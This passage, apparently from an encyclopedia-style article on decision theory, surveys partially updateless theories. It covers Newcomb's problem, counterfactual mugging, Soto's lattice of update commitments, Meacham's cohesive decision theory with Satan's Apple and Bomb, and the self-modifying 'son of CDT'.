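# Partial and Staged Updatelessness: Decision Theories That Update on Some Information but Not Other Information

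## Updating, updatelessness and the positions between them

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. On the usual view, an agent should be *updateful*, which means judging its options by everything it now knows. On the rival view, *updatelessness*, the agent should follow the plan that looked best before it learned anything, even if that plan now looks like a mistake. Some philosophers and forum writers have looked for *partially updateless* theories, in which only some information changes the standpoint from which the agent judges its options. These theories differ over which information should do so, and why.

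### Credences and expected utility

A *credence* is a degree of confidence, measured from 0 to 1. Suppose two fair coins have landed out of sight. They can have fallen in four ways, and a sensible agent gives each a credence of 1/4. She then learns that the first coin landed heads. The standard rule for responding is *conditionalization*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes in three steps. First, she lowers her credence in every possibility that conflicts with the news to 0. Second, she scales up the others by a common factor until they sum to 1, which gives the two remaining possibilities 1/2 each. Third, she resets her credence in any broader claim to the sum of her new credences in the possibilities that make it true, so her credence that at least one coin landed tails falls from 3/4 to 1/2. The credences she started with are her *prior*.

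The *expected utility* of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. All the examples below assume that the agent values every extra dollar equally, so a ticket that pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads is worth $5 by this measure.

Those probabilities have to depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. This ignores the fact that studying makes him more likely to pass. Decision theories differ over what kind of dependence should count. Causal decision theory (CDT) values an act by what it causes, while evidential decision theory (EDT) values it by what it is evidence for. The two usually agree, but they can disagree because one event can be evidence for another without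 causing it. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some reason to expect heads next time, even though the first toss does not affect the second.

### Newcomb's problem, with and without the lid

The standard case in which CDT and EDT disagree is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that she would take that box alone. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives the predictor a record of 99% accuracy. Under EDT, taking only the opaque box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000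 = $11,000, so the agent takes one. CDT recommends taking both, because nothing she does now can change what is in the opaque box, and whatever it contains, the two boxes together contain $1,000 more. Philosophers still debate the problem, and *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) starts from these two arguments.

In another version of the problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, will leave the $1,000 behind. An agent who can see the million learns nothing more about it from her own choice, so EDT now recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. If the predictor is accurate, followers of CDT and EDT will therefore usually find the second box empty and leave with only $1,000, as Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) point out in *Functional Decision Theory*. MacDermott and colleagues put the expected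 winnings of such agents at $11,000, against $990,010 for an agent who takes only the second box when it is full. Followers of either theory would have bound themselves to take one box if they had been offered the chance before the prediction.

So the trouble in the transparent version comes from updating and has little to do with causes versus evidence. When the agent sees that the box is full, she discards the possibility that it is empty and stops caring about how her conduct affects that possibility.

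### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) presents the same problem more starkly. The figures here come from a February 2024 forum post by the researcher Martín Soto. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. After heads, it asks the agent for $100 and gives her nothing in return. After tails, it pays her $1,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid the $100 after heads. The coin lands heads, and the predictor asks for the $100.

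What the agent should do depends on when she does the sum. Before the toss she can compare *policies*, that is, rules that assign an act to each body of evidence she might come to have. (The philosopher Christopher Meacham's "comprehensive strategy" is a version of the same idea.) The policy of paying after heads is worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450,

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss she knows that the coin landed heads. The tails possibility, where all the gain was, has dropped to zero, and paying is now worth minus $100. Her aims are the same as before, and so is her opinion of the predictor.

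Nesov's own version swaps heads and tails and sets the prize at $10,000, which makes the paying policy worth $4,950. He also stipulates that the agent first hears of the deal after the coin has landed, so she could not have signed a contract beforehand, and that she will never meet the predictor again, so a reputation for paying is of no use to her. According to the wiki of the forum LessWrong, people generally agree that an agent who can commit herself in advance should do so. They disagree about whether an agent who never committed should pay. Followers of CDT and EDT keep their $100. An updateless agent pays, because the policy that was best by her prior includes paying after heads.

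Paying in counterfactual mugging is harder to accept than leaving $1,000 in a transparent box. The forum post *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes problems in which updateless reasoning benefits the agent doing the reasoning from problems in which it benefits other possible selves that the agent no longer believes exist. Counterfactual mugging is the second type, and paying has the higher expected value only when calculated from the prior. One reader replied that a different possible self gains in both types, and that the real difference is that the agent whom the mugger asks for money exists whether or not she would pay, whereas in the other problems a different choice can mean that her situation never arises. On either account, the mugged agent gives up $100 and gets nothing for it in the world she is in, so the case is a good test of how far someone will accept updatelessness.

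Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin with the parity of the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The predictor looks up the digit, asks for money if it is even, and would have paid out if it were odd. The digit is 8, but an agent who has never computed it can be as unsure of its parity as of a coin toss. An unknown mathematical fact used in this way is called a *logical coin*. Unlike a physical coin, which could have landed the other way, the digit could not have been odd. In the discussion under the post, Wei Dai, the originator of updateless decision theory, doubted that there is any objective answer to what an agent would do if the digit were odd. There is an answer to what she would do if *told* that it was odd, since one can run her decision procedure on that input.

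### A general scheme

The partially updateless theories come from different people who use different notations. To make the theories easier to compare, we describe them all below in a common notation that isn't taken from any of them.

Let *e* be all the evidence the agent has. Split it into a part *g*, on which she conditions her prior, and a remainder, which she keeps out. For each policy π, work out

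EU(π | *g*) = Σ P(*o* | π, *g*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, U(*o*) is the utility of an outcome, and P(*o* | π, *g*) is its probability, given *g*, if she follows π. Pick the policy with the highest total. Then perform the act that this policy assigns to *e*, the whole of her evidence with the remainder included.

The agent is updateful if *g* contains all her information and fully updateless if it contains none. In counterfactual mugging, paying has an expected value of $450 if *g* excludes the result of the coin flip and minus $100 if *g* includes it.

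The scheme is neutral between CDT and EDT, since one can read "if she follows π" causally or evidentially. The causal reading needs some care at the updateful end. MacDermott and colleagues remark that it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which choosing a whole policy, given all one's evidence, differs from choosing a single act. That seems right for EDT, but their own table of verdicts contains an exception for CDT. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the agent observes nothing about the prediction, so she has nothing to update on. Yet she takes one box under "updateless CDT" and two under CDT, because her policy, unlike her act, caused the prediction. The scheme can accommodate this by stipulating that a policy has effects only from the standpoint that *g* describes. Once *g* includes the fact that the predictor has already made its prediction, no policy can change that prediction,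 and setting *g* to everything gives back ordinary CDT.

Settings between the extremes need not give answers between the extremes. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a second predictor, an anti-mugger, who asks for nothing and rewards exactly those who would have refused the mugger. Suppose the agent will meet the anti-mugger with probability *p* and the mugger otherwise, and the reward is $1,000. A policy of paying the mugger is worth (1 − *p*) × $450 and a policy of refusing is worth *p* × $1,000, so paying is better only if *p* is below 9/29, or about 31%.

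Suppose that *p* is one half, the agent meets the mugger, and the coin lands heads. If she is fully updateless, she refuses, because by her prior, refusing was worth $500 and paying only $225. If she is updateful, she also refuses, since paying can only cost her $100. But if she conditions on which predictor she has met and not on how the coin fell, she ignores the anti-mugger and still averages over the toss. Paying is then worth $450, so she pays, although she would refuse under either extreme. A partially updateless theory therefore can't in general be a mere compromise between the two, and its verdicts need their own defence.

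### How an updateless agent uses information

An updateless agent can still respond to evidence. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the first statement of updateless decision theory, includes an example that shows how. Someone draws balls one at a time from an urn of five red and five white balls, without putting them back. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. It earns a logarithmic score, which is highest on average when it states the probability that the evidence supports. Dai's agent, which he describes as an AI's decision algorithm, never conditionalizes. It looks for the rule for turning histories of draws into stated probabilities that has the best average score over all possible orders of the balls. The best rule is to divide the number of red balls left by the total number left, which gives exactly the same probabilities as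 conditionalization: 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball, and 3/8 after two.

The agreement is no accident. Suppose that what the agent earns after any body of evidence *e* depends only on what she does when she has *e*. Then the value of a policy is a sum with one term for each *e*,

EU(π) = Σ P(*e*) × V(π(*e*), *e*),

where V(*a*, *e*) is the expected utility of act *a* given *e*. Each of her acts turns up in one term and no other. The best policy is therefore the one that makes every term as large as possible, and within a term the best act is simply the one an updateful agent would choose after learning *e* (provided that her prior gave *e* some credence to begin with). Dai makes the same point from the inside. On receiving an input, the algorithm can ignore any possible world in which it never gets that input and which doesn't depend on what it does with it. Such a world adds the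 same amount to every option, so there is no need to set its probability to zero.

In counterfactual mugging, the agent can't maximise each term of the sum separately, because what she would do after heads affects both. Paying costs her $100 in the heads term and earns her $1,000 in the tails term. Arbital's online reference entry *Updateless decision theories* gives a similar account, in which updating and choosing by policy coincide in normal problems but can differ when the payoff depends on how the agent would behave given inputs she did not receive. Likewise, any two settings of *g* can disagree only where acts in one branch affect payoffs in another and one setting still counts a branch that the other has discarded.

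### Why the middle positions form a lattice

Soto points out that the theories between zero and full updatelessness form a lattice. Some of them cannot be ranked against each other as more or less updateless, so the theories do not all fit on a single scale, but any two have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound.

An example with two coin flips shows the positions between updating and updatelessness. Two predictors each run a counterfactual mugging at the usual stakes, each with its own fair coin. Both coins land heads, and both predictors ask for $100. The agent may condition on neither result, on one, or on both.

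| The agent conditions on | First predictor | Second predictor | Value before the tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither coin | pays | pays | $900 |
| the first coin only | refuses | pays | $450 |
| the second coin only | pays | refuses | $450 |
| both coins | refuses | refuses | $0 |

The agent in the top row updates on less than all the others, and the agent in the bottom row updates on more. The two in the middle are not comparable, because each updates on something that the other does not, and they give opposite answers to both predictors. Ranking them by how much they exclude would not help, since they exclude the same amount. With three facts there are eight positions, and with *n* facts there are 2ⁿ.

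Soto builds a formal account on this picture in a second post from the same week. He says that a decision procedure updates on *p* if *p* is computationally upstream of the agent's acts, meaning that some act would have been different had *p* been different. An updateless commitment is a commitment not to update on any proposition in some set. The agent is fully updateful if the set is empty and fully updateless if it contains everything she could learn. One commitment is more updateful than another if its set is a proper subset of the other's.

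The definition is broader than the sense of updating in the general scheme. Taken literally, it implies that the agent at the urn updates on the colour of every ball, because her answers vary with the colours, even though she compared her policies from a prior that never changed. An agent who updated on nothing in this sense would have to do the same thing whatever she learned. Soto doesn't want that consequence, and agreed in discussion that an updateless agent may let a later act depend on later information whenever its prior favours the dependence. It seems better, then, to distinguish the question of whether a fact can affect what the agent does from the question of whether it changes the standpoint from which she compares policies. The partially updateless theories disagree about the second question.

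The rest of the formalism deals with agents that have limited resources. If there are infinitely many facts to learn, there are uncountably many sets of them. But an agent must be able to carry out its commitment, so the commitment must be a finite program that accepts some pieces of information and rejects others, and there are only countably many such programs. Some use a short list ("update on everything except these" or "update only on these"). Others apply a test, which may be as simple as rejecting any sentence that contains a certain word or as elaborate as running a copy of the agent's whole reasoning on each item. A copy used this way may already have learned what the agent hoped to keep out.

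The agent also lacks a full list of the facts. Soto gives her a stock of statements she has thought of and a stock of programs she knows about. For each program, she knows some statements that it accepts and some that it rejects, but she can't yet tell about the rest. When she learns that a program accepts a given statement, that is a new fact, and it joins her stock of statements. She therefore deliberates in steps. At each step she can think further about a statement or a program, or she can stop and commit to a program whose behaviour she only partly foresees. Real agents also have vague hunches about whole areas of what they might learn. Soto sketches ways to represent these hunches, but concludes that more formal detail would do little to settle which commitments an agent should make.

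## Cohesive decision theory: acting on the plan one would have bound oneself to

Cohesive decision theory, which Meacham proposed in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), is a close philosophical relative of full updatelessness. It tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do at the start, whether or not she had the chance to bind herself. The theory has two versions, and how much of the agent's information each one excludes depends on what "the start" means.

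### Satan's Apple

The theory grew out of a puzzle about infinitely many choices. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from the Garden of Eden. In Meacham's version, the first piece is half the apple and worth 1/2 a unit of utility, the next is a quarter and worth 1/4, and so on, while expulsion lowers Eve's utility by 10 units. Satan offers the pieces one at a time, faster and faster, and finishes in two minutes.

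Suppose that Eve's answer to one offer neither influences her other answers nor gives her any evidence about them. If she is going to take infinitely many of the other pieces, she will lose the Garden whether or not she takes the first piece, so she is better off taking it. If she is going to take only finitely many, one more will not make her lose the Garden. So she takes the first piece under both CDT and EDT, and the same reasoning applies to every later piece. She ends up with 1 − 10 = −9 units, a result she could have foreseen. She would have had 0 if she had refused every piece, and almost 1 if she had stopped after a hundred.

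Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists, accept that Eve is rationally required to take every piece. To make this easier to accept, they replace her with advisers, one for each piece, who decide at the same time in separate cubicles and care only about her interests. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37, and each of the others should do the same for their own piece. Arntzenius and colleagues also reject any extra norm on which the whole sequence is irrational even though each choice in it is rational, because people only ever face particular decisions at particular times.

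On their account, Eve gets into trouble because she can't bind herself. If she could irrevocably limit herself to the first million pieces, she could stay in the Garden. But the binding would have to be very strong, because, as the philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out to them, if she still had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, she would take infinitely many with probability 1. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, add that agents like Eve are open to a money pump, a series of trades that each look good but together guarantee a loss, even though nothing seems wrong with their preferences.

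### The Binding Principle

Meacham identifies a general claim behind this defence, the *Binding Principle*, and the defence's three proponents confirmed to him that they held it. According to this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Agents who can bind themselves have extra options, since at every point they can pick any complete plan and go straight to the outcome that following it would have produced. Extra willpower would not be enough, because an iron-willed follower of CDT would plan to do what CDT recommends at each step and would then eat the whole apple.

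The principle also affects other debates. Defenders of EDT ask two-boxers in Newcomb's problem why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. Causal decision theorists can reply that EDT makes its own followers poor in other cases, such as the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Meacham takes another case from Frank Arntzenius's *No Regrets* (2007), which argues that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions, and that EDT violates this rule while CDT does not.

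In this case, the Yankees play the Red Sox ten times, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees gains $1 if they win and loses $2 if they don't. A bet on the Red Sox gains $2 if they win and loses $1 if they don't. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win her bet, but not which team will win the game.

A follower of CDT ignores the announcement, because it gives her no information about what causes either team to win. She backs the Yankees every time, which is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 a game, or $7 over the series. A follower of EDT updates on the announcement. If she hears that she will win, the Red Sox bet wins her $2 and the Yankees bet $1. If she hears that she will lose, the Red Sox bet loses her $1 and the Yankees bet $2. She therefore backs the Red Sox whatever she hears, and can expect to lose $7 over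 the series.

Suppose that she could bind herself to a policy before hearing anything. The case requires that the predictor can always make a true announcement, which rules out policies of switching teams depending on what she hears. If she would back the Red Sox on hearing "win" and the Yankees on hearing "lose", either announcement would be false whenever the Yankees won. If she would do the opposite, either would be false whenever the Red Sox won. She can therefore back the Yankees throughout, which is worth $7, or the Red Sox throughout, which is worth −$7. EDT itself recommends binding herself to the Yankees.

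If the Binding Principle is true, neither the baseball case nor the transparent Newcomb problem is an argument against EDT. The principle doesn't help CDT in the ordinary Newcomb problem if the predictor made its prediction before the agent was born. No binding act of hers can then cause a different prediction, so she takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The principle therefore helps EDT in this dispute, which is awkward for causal decision theorists who rely on it. The baseball case may be a weak argument anyway. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, find it odd that the predictions concern whether bets will win, and that the argument applies only to long-run tendencies.

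Meacham thinks the principle is false, and argues by analogy with an older dispute. In Death in Damascus, a man must be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and Death will be waiting in whichever city he has predicted the man will choose. As soon as the man leans towards one city, CDT favours the other. Some philosophers have replied that this instability tends to disappear if the man can perform a *mixed act*, such as letting a coin decide. But a man with a coin that Death cannot predict faces a different and much easier problem, because he survives half the time, while the man in the original case is almost certain to die. Good advice to the man with the coin doesn't excuse bad advice to the man without one. Likewise, saying that Eve would be fine if she could bind herself only tells us that she would be fine in a different situation.

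Meacham accepts the more modest principle that a bad result isn't a fault in any particular decision theory if *no* theory could avoid it without binding. He introduces cohesive decision theory to show that this principle doesn't excuse CDT and EDT, since Eve can follow it and stay in the Garden.

This argument removes a general excuse, but a particular verdict may still have other support. For example, the adviser argument does not depend on what Eve would do if she could bind herself. Someone who finds each of her choices rational can give up the Binding Principle and keep the verdict, but must then admit that the verdict counts against the theory to some extent.

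### The two formulas

Meacham's *comprehensive strategy* assigns an act to every decision problem that the agent might face, where a decision problem consists of her credences, her utilities and her options at the time. As in updateless decision theory, what she has learned can guide her acts but plays no part in ranking the strategies. The first version of the theory ranks them by their *cohesive expected utility*,

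CoEU(*s*) = Σ ic(*w* : *s*) × iu(*w*),

where *s* is a strategy, the sum runs over possible worlds *w*, and ic and iu are the agent's initial credences and initial utilities. In the evidential version, ic(*w* : *s*) is her initial credence in *w* given that she follows *s*. In the causal version, it is roughly the credence that *w* would get if she supposed herself to follow *s* while holding fixed whatever *s* doesn't cause. She should do what the highest-ranked strategy prescribes for the problem in front of her. In the general scheme, *g* is then empty, apart from anything that her initial credences already took into account.

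The evidential version bets on the Yankees, takes one transparent box and pays in counterfactual mugging. Satan's Apple has no best strategy, because taking the first *n* pieces and then stopping is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which keeps rising with *n*. For such cases Meacham permits any strategy whose value is within a tiny margin of the upper limit. If the margin is 1/1000, Eve may plan to stop after any number of pieces from ten upwards. When she reaches the fiftieth piece, she may refuse it or take it, because stopping after 49 and stopping after 50 are both within the margin. The same is true of every piece after the tenth, so she could take them all without ever making a choice that the theory forbids. Meacham acknowledges that his theory permits Eve to stop but does not require her to.

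The second version is

CoEU₂(*s*) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) Σⱼ icᵢ(*w*ⱼ : *s*) × u(*w*ⱼ).

Here u stands for the agent's current utilities. The formula also allows her to be unsure what her initial credences were. Each icᵢ is a set of initial credences she might have had, and cr(icᵢ) is her current credence that she had that set.

The change of utilities matters to someone whose aims have changed. Suppose she once cared only about the happiness of sentient beings and now cares only about money. Under the first formula she should keep promoting happiness, while under the second she should rank strategies by how much money they bring in.

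A variant of counterfactual mugging illustrates the change to the credences. The agent can't remember whether her prior for heads was 50% or 95%. At the usual stakes, a policy of paying is worth $450 under the 50% prior and 0.95 × (−$100) + 0.05 × $1,000 = −$45 under the 95% prior. If she thinks she is equally likely to have had either prior, paying is worth ½ × $450 + ½ × (−$45) = $202.50, so she pays. But if she first finds an old diary in which she called the coin heavily biased towards heads, and her credence that she had the 50% prior drops to 5%, paying is worth 0.05 × $450 + 0.95 × (−$45) = −$20.25, so she refuses.

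The second version is therefore partially updateless. Evidence about what her prior was changes the standpoint from which she compares policies, while evidence about the coin is supposed to leave it unchanged. But the two are hard to separate. If she believes that her prior, whichever it was, matched the coin's true bias, then seeing heads is evidence that she had the 95% prior. Seeing heads therefore lowers her credence in the 50% prior from 1/2 to about 34%, and the value of paying from $202.50 to about $126.

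### What counts as an initial credence

Taken literally, an agent's initial credences are the first ones she ever had. Meacham is uneasy about this reading because it seems arbitrary to favour her first credences over, for example, her last. He prefers *ur-priors*, the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. Objective Bayesians think ur-priors are the same for everyone, while subjective Bayesians allow them to differ from person to person. Dennis Whitcomb suggested to him a third reading, in which initial credences are those of an ideal subject in the agent's situation.

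The choice between these readings can change what the theory recommends. Suppose that an agent in the ordinary Newcomb problem has been certain from the beginning that the opaque box is empty. Given any strategy, she expects it to be empty, so even the evidential version tells her to take both boxes. This could happen on the literal reading, if she came into existence with that belief, but it could hardly happen with objective ur-priors, since nobody without evidence ought to be certain of what is in a particular box.

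Meacham doesn't think that the complaint about not being rich works against such an agent. It works against people who expect one-boxers to do better but take two boxes anyway, and this agent never expected one-boxers to do better. A critic might answer that if the predictor had, say, a 99.9% chance of being right, one-boxing had the better prospects according to the objective chances. Meacham replies that if the agent didn't know the chances, the critic is exploiting her ignorance, and if she did know them, the fault lies in her credences for not matching them.

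The causal version has a different limit, which it shares with CDT for agents who can bind themselves. It recommends taking both boxes if the prediction was made before the agent existed, because no strategy of hers could have caused a different prediction. Isaacs and Levinstein's summary of the theory places the imagined act of binding both at the start of the agent's life and before every prediction. When a prediction precedes her birth, these are different times, and the causal version's recommendation depends on which is used. She would take one box if she could bind herself before the prediction, but two if she could bind herself only from birth.

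### Resolute and sophisticated choice

Other theories of choice over time also use plans. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will do later, treats that as fixed, and picks the best option now given that. A *resolute* chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and sticks to it, even when she would otherwise prefer something else. Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in 1990, and Meacham groups his view with similar proposals by David Gauthier and Michael Bratman.

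Sophisticated and resolute agents act differently in a case from Isaacs and Levinstein. It is Newcomb's problem, except that the experimenters will show the agent what is in the opaque box unless she pays them $1 not to. A sophisticated follower of EDT knows that she would take both boxes after seeing inside, and that the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. If she stays ignorant, she will take only the opaque box and probably find $1 million in it. So she pays $1 to avoid free information. A resolute agent keeps her dollar, resolves to take only the opaque box, and does so even after seeing what is in it.

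An agent who follows evidential cohesive decision theory also keeps the dollar, but Meacham stresses that his theory requires no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment. This matters in Nesov's counterfactual mugging, which the agent doesn't see coming. A resolute agent has no earlier plan to stick to, but a cohesive agent pays, because that is what she would have planned to do. Resolute choice is the stricter theory in Satan's Apple, where it obliges Eve to stop at a certain piece if she planned to stop there.

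Sophisticated choice does better when the agent can't trust herself. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but believes that she will start drinking if she goes. A sophisticated chooser stays at home. Cohesive decision theory recommends going to the bar, because going and not drinking is better than staying at home, and the formulas evaluate each strategy on the assumption that she follows it. Meacham lists this among the theory's counterintuitive consequences.

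One could reply that she will be fine if she follows all of the theory's advice, which includes not drinking, but she has good reason to think that she won't follow all of it. A natural fix is to restrict the theory to strategies that the agent is likely to carry out. But the theory might then lose its advantage in Satan's Apple, since Eve may be just as sure that she will keep taking pieces. A defender would need to explain why weakness of will limits which strategies are available to an agent while a settled habit of maximising expected utility doesn't.

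### Why defer to a prior?

Meacham reports that several people asked him why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial credences when she now has better ones. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by one's current credences, anyone asking this assumes that the standard theory is right. If it means following cohesive decision theory, the agent is already doing what is reasonable given her current credences. If the question is instead why anyone should believe cohesive decision theory, he answers that it gives intuitively correct verdicts.

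That relies entirely on the verdicts and doesn't give someone who has just lost the coin toss a reason to care what she would have planned. The forum post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests that she should cooperate with her past self, which it presents as a consideration from outside decision theory. This reason may help someone who once held the prior in question, but no past self need ever have held an ur-prior.

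Meacham also argues that a good decision theory should be *self-recommending*, an idea he takes from Brian Skyrms. A theory is self-recommending if the strategies its followers act on are among those it ranks highest. Meacham applies this test only to agents who expect to conditionalize, keep the same utilities and go on following the theory, which excludes the alcoholic. EDT still fails in the transparent Newcomb problem, and CDT fails in Satan's Apple. Cohesive decision theory is designed to pass, but Meacham adds a caution about the first version, because his definition of the test assumes a rule that depends only on current credences, utilities and options.

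Pettigrew (2023) gives a short argument for taking such tests seriously in *On choosing how to choose*. Suppose a theory is correct about which options are permissible, and it classes using itself as impermissible. Then using it really is impermissible. But it can't be irrational for an ideal agent to use a theory whose verdicts are all correct, so no correct theory can undermine itself. Pettigrew finds that expected utility theory passes his test, and Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) uphold that result in *Choosing How to Choose*. This doesn't contradict Meacham, because Pettigrew assumes that the agent's options are independent of the state of the world, and tests the theory on single decisions. The failures Meacham describes depend on a predictor or an infinite series of offers.

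A defender of EDT can resist Pettigrew's argument in cases that involve a predictor. She can say that the predictor in the transparent-box case rewards people for being disposed to choose badly, so a theory could be correct about every choice and still leave the people who hold it with less money.

Pettigrew also mentions philosophers who distrust any argument from sequences of choices. They treat each decision as made by a different self, or "time slice", so a series of choices that is bad overall need not show that any self was irrational. A stronger view, *time-slice rationality*, holds that what an agent ought to do now depends only on what she is like now. Taken literally, Meacham's first formula conflicts with this view, since two people who are exactly alike today might have to act differently because their first credences differed. The second formula doesn't, because it uses only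 the agent's present utilities and her present opinion about her prior. Time-slice theorists could therefore accept the second formula, although they would have little reason to be persuaded by Satan's Apple.

### Bomb

If cohesive decision theory should be judged by its verdicts, its hardest test may be Bomb, a case William MacAskill devised in 2019 as an objection to functional decision theory. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and if she takes that box she will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box if and only if it predicted that she would take the right one. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases, and it left a note saying it had predicted that she would take the right box. She is the last person in the universe, so nobody else will learn what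 she did.

An updateful agent pays the $100. The evidential version of cohesive decision theory instead compares policies as she would have before seeing the bomb. If her policy is to take the left box even when she sees a bomb in it, her chance of burning is 10⁻²⁴, and otherwise she pays nothing. If her policy is to take the right box, she is almost certain to lose $100. Unless burning to death is worse than losing $100 × 10²⁴, or $10²⁶, the first policy is better, and she should take the left box even though she can see the bomb in it.

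The causal version can avoid this. If the predictor died before the agent was born, none of her strategies affects where the bomb is, so she pays $100 and lives. For the same reason, the causal version loses her a million dollars in Newcomb's problem when the prediction came before her birth. If the predictor made its prediction during her lifetime and after the time of her initial credences, she must also take the bomb under the causal version.

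The agent in the example knows that she will burn if she takes the left box, though a defender can point out that only about one in a trillion trillion agents with that policy burns and the rest save $100. Wei Dai has conceded that Bomb and counterfactual mugging have some force as objections for humans. Humans seem to have *indexical values*, meaning that they care especially about themselves in the situation they are in, and what they care about changes with what they observe. Updateless decision theory leaves such values out because its utility function is fixed from the start. Dai is unsure whether these values are justified. If they are, the agent's reluctance to burn for the sake of her counterparts is more than a failure to think clearly about policies.

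### How close it is to updateless decision theory

Dai made these remarks in online exchanges that also involved Sylvester Kollin, who writes on decision theory. Dai had wondered why academic philosophers had not arrived at his ideas. Kollin replied that Meacham had come close to them, and that the causal and evidential versions of Meacham's theory are basically "updateless CDT" and "updateless EDT". Kollin distinguished both from resolute choice, which requires an agent's plans to be consistent over time but doesn't require her to maximise expected utility as calculated from her prior.

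Dai agreed about the equivalence, but thought his own theory had a further ingredient. An agent who follows it thinks of herself as an algorithm and considers what would follow if that algorithm gave a certain output wherever it runs. Functional decision theory has a similar ingredient. Isaacs and Levinstein explain that it works much like CDT, except that it treats the predictor's choice as depending on the agent's decision procedure. It can therefore recommend taking one box even if the predictor made the prediction before the agent was born, whereas causal cohesive decision theory recommends taking both in that case. The evidential version of cohesive decision theory is closer to Dai's original proposal, which he describes as evidential rather than causal.

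Kollin believed that philosophers had hardly discussed cohesive decision theory, perhaps because Meacham used it mainly as a counterexample and discussed its independent interest in a footnote. Isaacs and Levinstein mention it in reply to David Lewis's charge that EDT recommends an irrational policy of managing the news. They agree with Lewis about EDT but don't think one-boxing proves it. A cohesive agent takes one box because this fits the plan she would have made, not because doing so would be good news.

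Their own case against EDT shows how much it matters whether an agent uses his initial or his updated credences. Captors toss a fair coin, and will torture John if it lands tails and free him if it lands heads. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red with 90% probability after tails and green with 90% probability after heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red as well. He then forgets the round. John knows that he will always decide the same way. If he doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he does, the chance is somewhat lower, because an earlier payment may have made the light red. EDT therefore recommends paying, even though paying doesn't affect the coin. By his initial credences, the chance of torture is 50% whatever his policy, so the evidential version of cohesive decision theory recommends not paying.

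## Updateless only from a chosen date

Cohesive decision theory has the agent evaluate policies from the standpoint of the start of her life or earlier, but the standpoint could also be later. The agent would take her beliefs at a chosen time *t* as her prior and judge policies by that prior from then on. In the general scheme, *g* is whatever she knew at *t*. What she learns after *t* can still guide her acts, as the colours of the balls guide Dai's agent at the urn, but it does not affect how she ranks policies.

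If she never forgets anything, an earlier date means a smaller *g*, so the dated positions form a single chain through the lattice. Suppose she faces the two muggings with two coins, and hears about the first coin on Tuesday and the second on Wednesday. Depending on her date, she conditions on neither result, on the first alone, or on both, but never on the second alone.

Writers on the subject have mostly treated this position as a prediction about what a follower of CDT or EDT would turn herself into if she could rewrite her own decision procedure.

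### What a CDT agent would turn into

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, imagines people who have evolved the ability to make resolutions they can't reconsider. If a follower of CDT facing Newcomb's problem resolves, before the predictor examines her, to take only one box, her resolution causes the predictor to put the million in the box, so CDT recommends making it. Yudkowsky argues that followers of CDT and EDT would choose to imitate his theory on a large class of problems. The class doesn't include every problem, because a resolution can't causally affect an examination that is already over.

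Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* shows where the limit falls. Suppose the predictor will visit at 7:30. At 7:00 a follower of CDT would pay $100 for an assistant to stand nearby and threaten to shoot her unless she leaves the $1,000 behind. At 8:00 she would pay another $100 to send the assistant away. If she can rewrite herself at 7:00, she doesn't need the assistant. She will want her later self to take one box if the predictor relies on a brain scan from 8:00, and both boxes if it relies on a scan from 6:00, because at 7:00 she can affect only the later scan. She will want this even though the two scans may be equally informative, since a good predictor who scans her at 6:00 can foresee how she will rewrite herself.

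The same cutoff applies when she plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of herself. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but in Arbital's version they get $2 each if both cooperate and only $1 each if both defect. The rewritten agent cooperates with a selfish clone made after 7:00 and defects against one made before, even if the earlier clone has rewritten itself in the same way.

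This successor is usually called *son of CDT*. According to Arbital, it follows logical decision theory for correlations formed after 7:00 and CDT for those formed before. Under logical decision theories, which include functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if she controlled the output of her decision algorithm wherever it runs.

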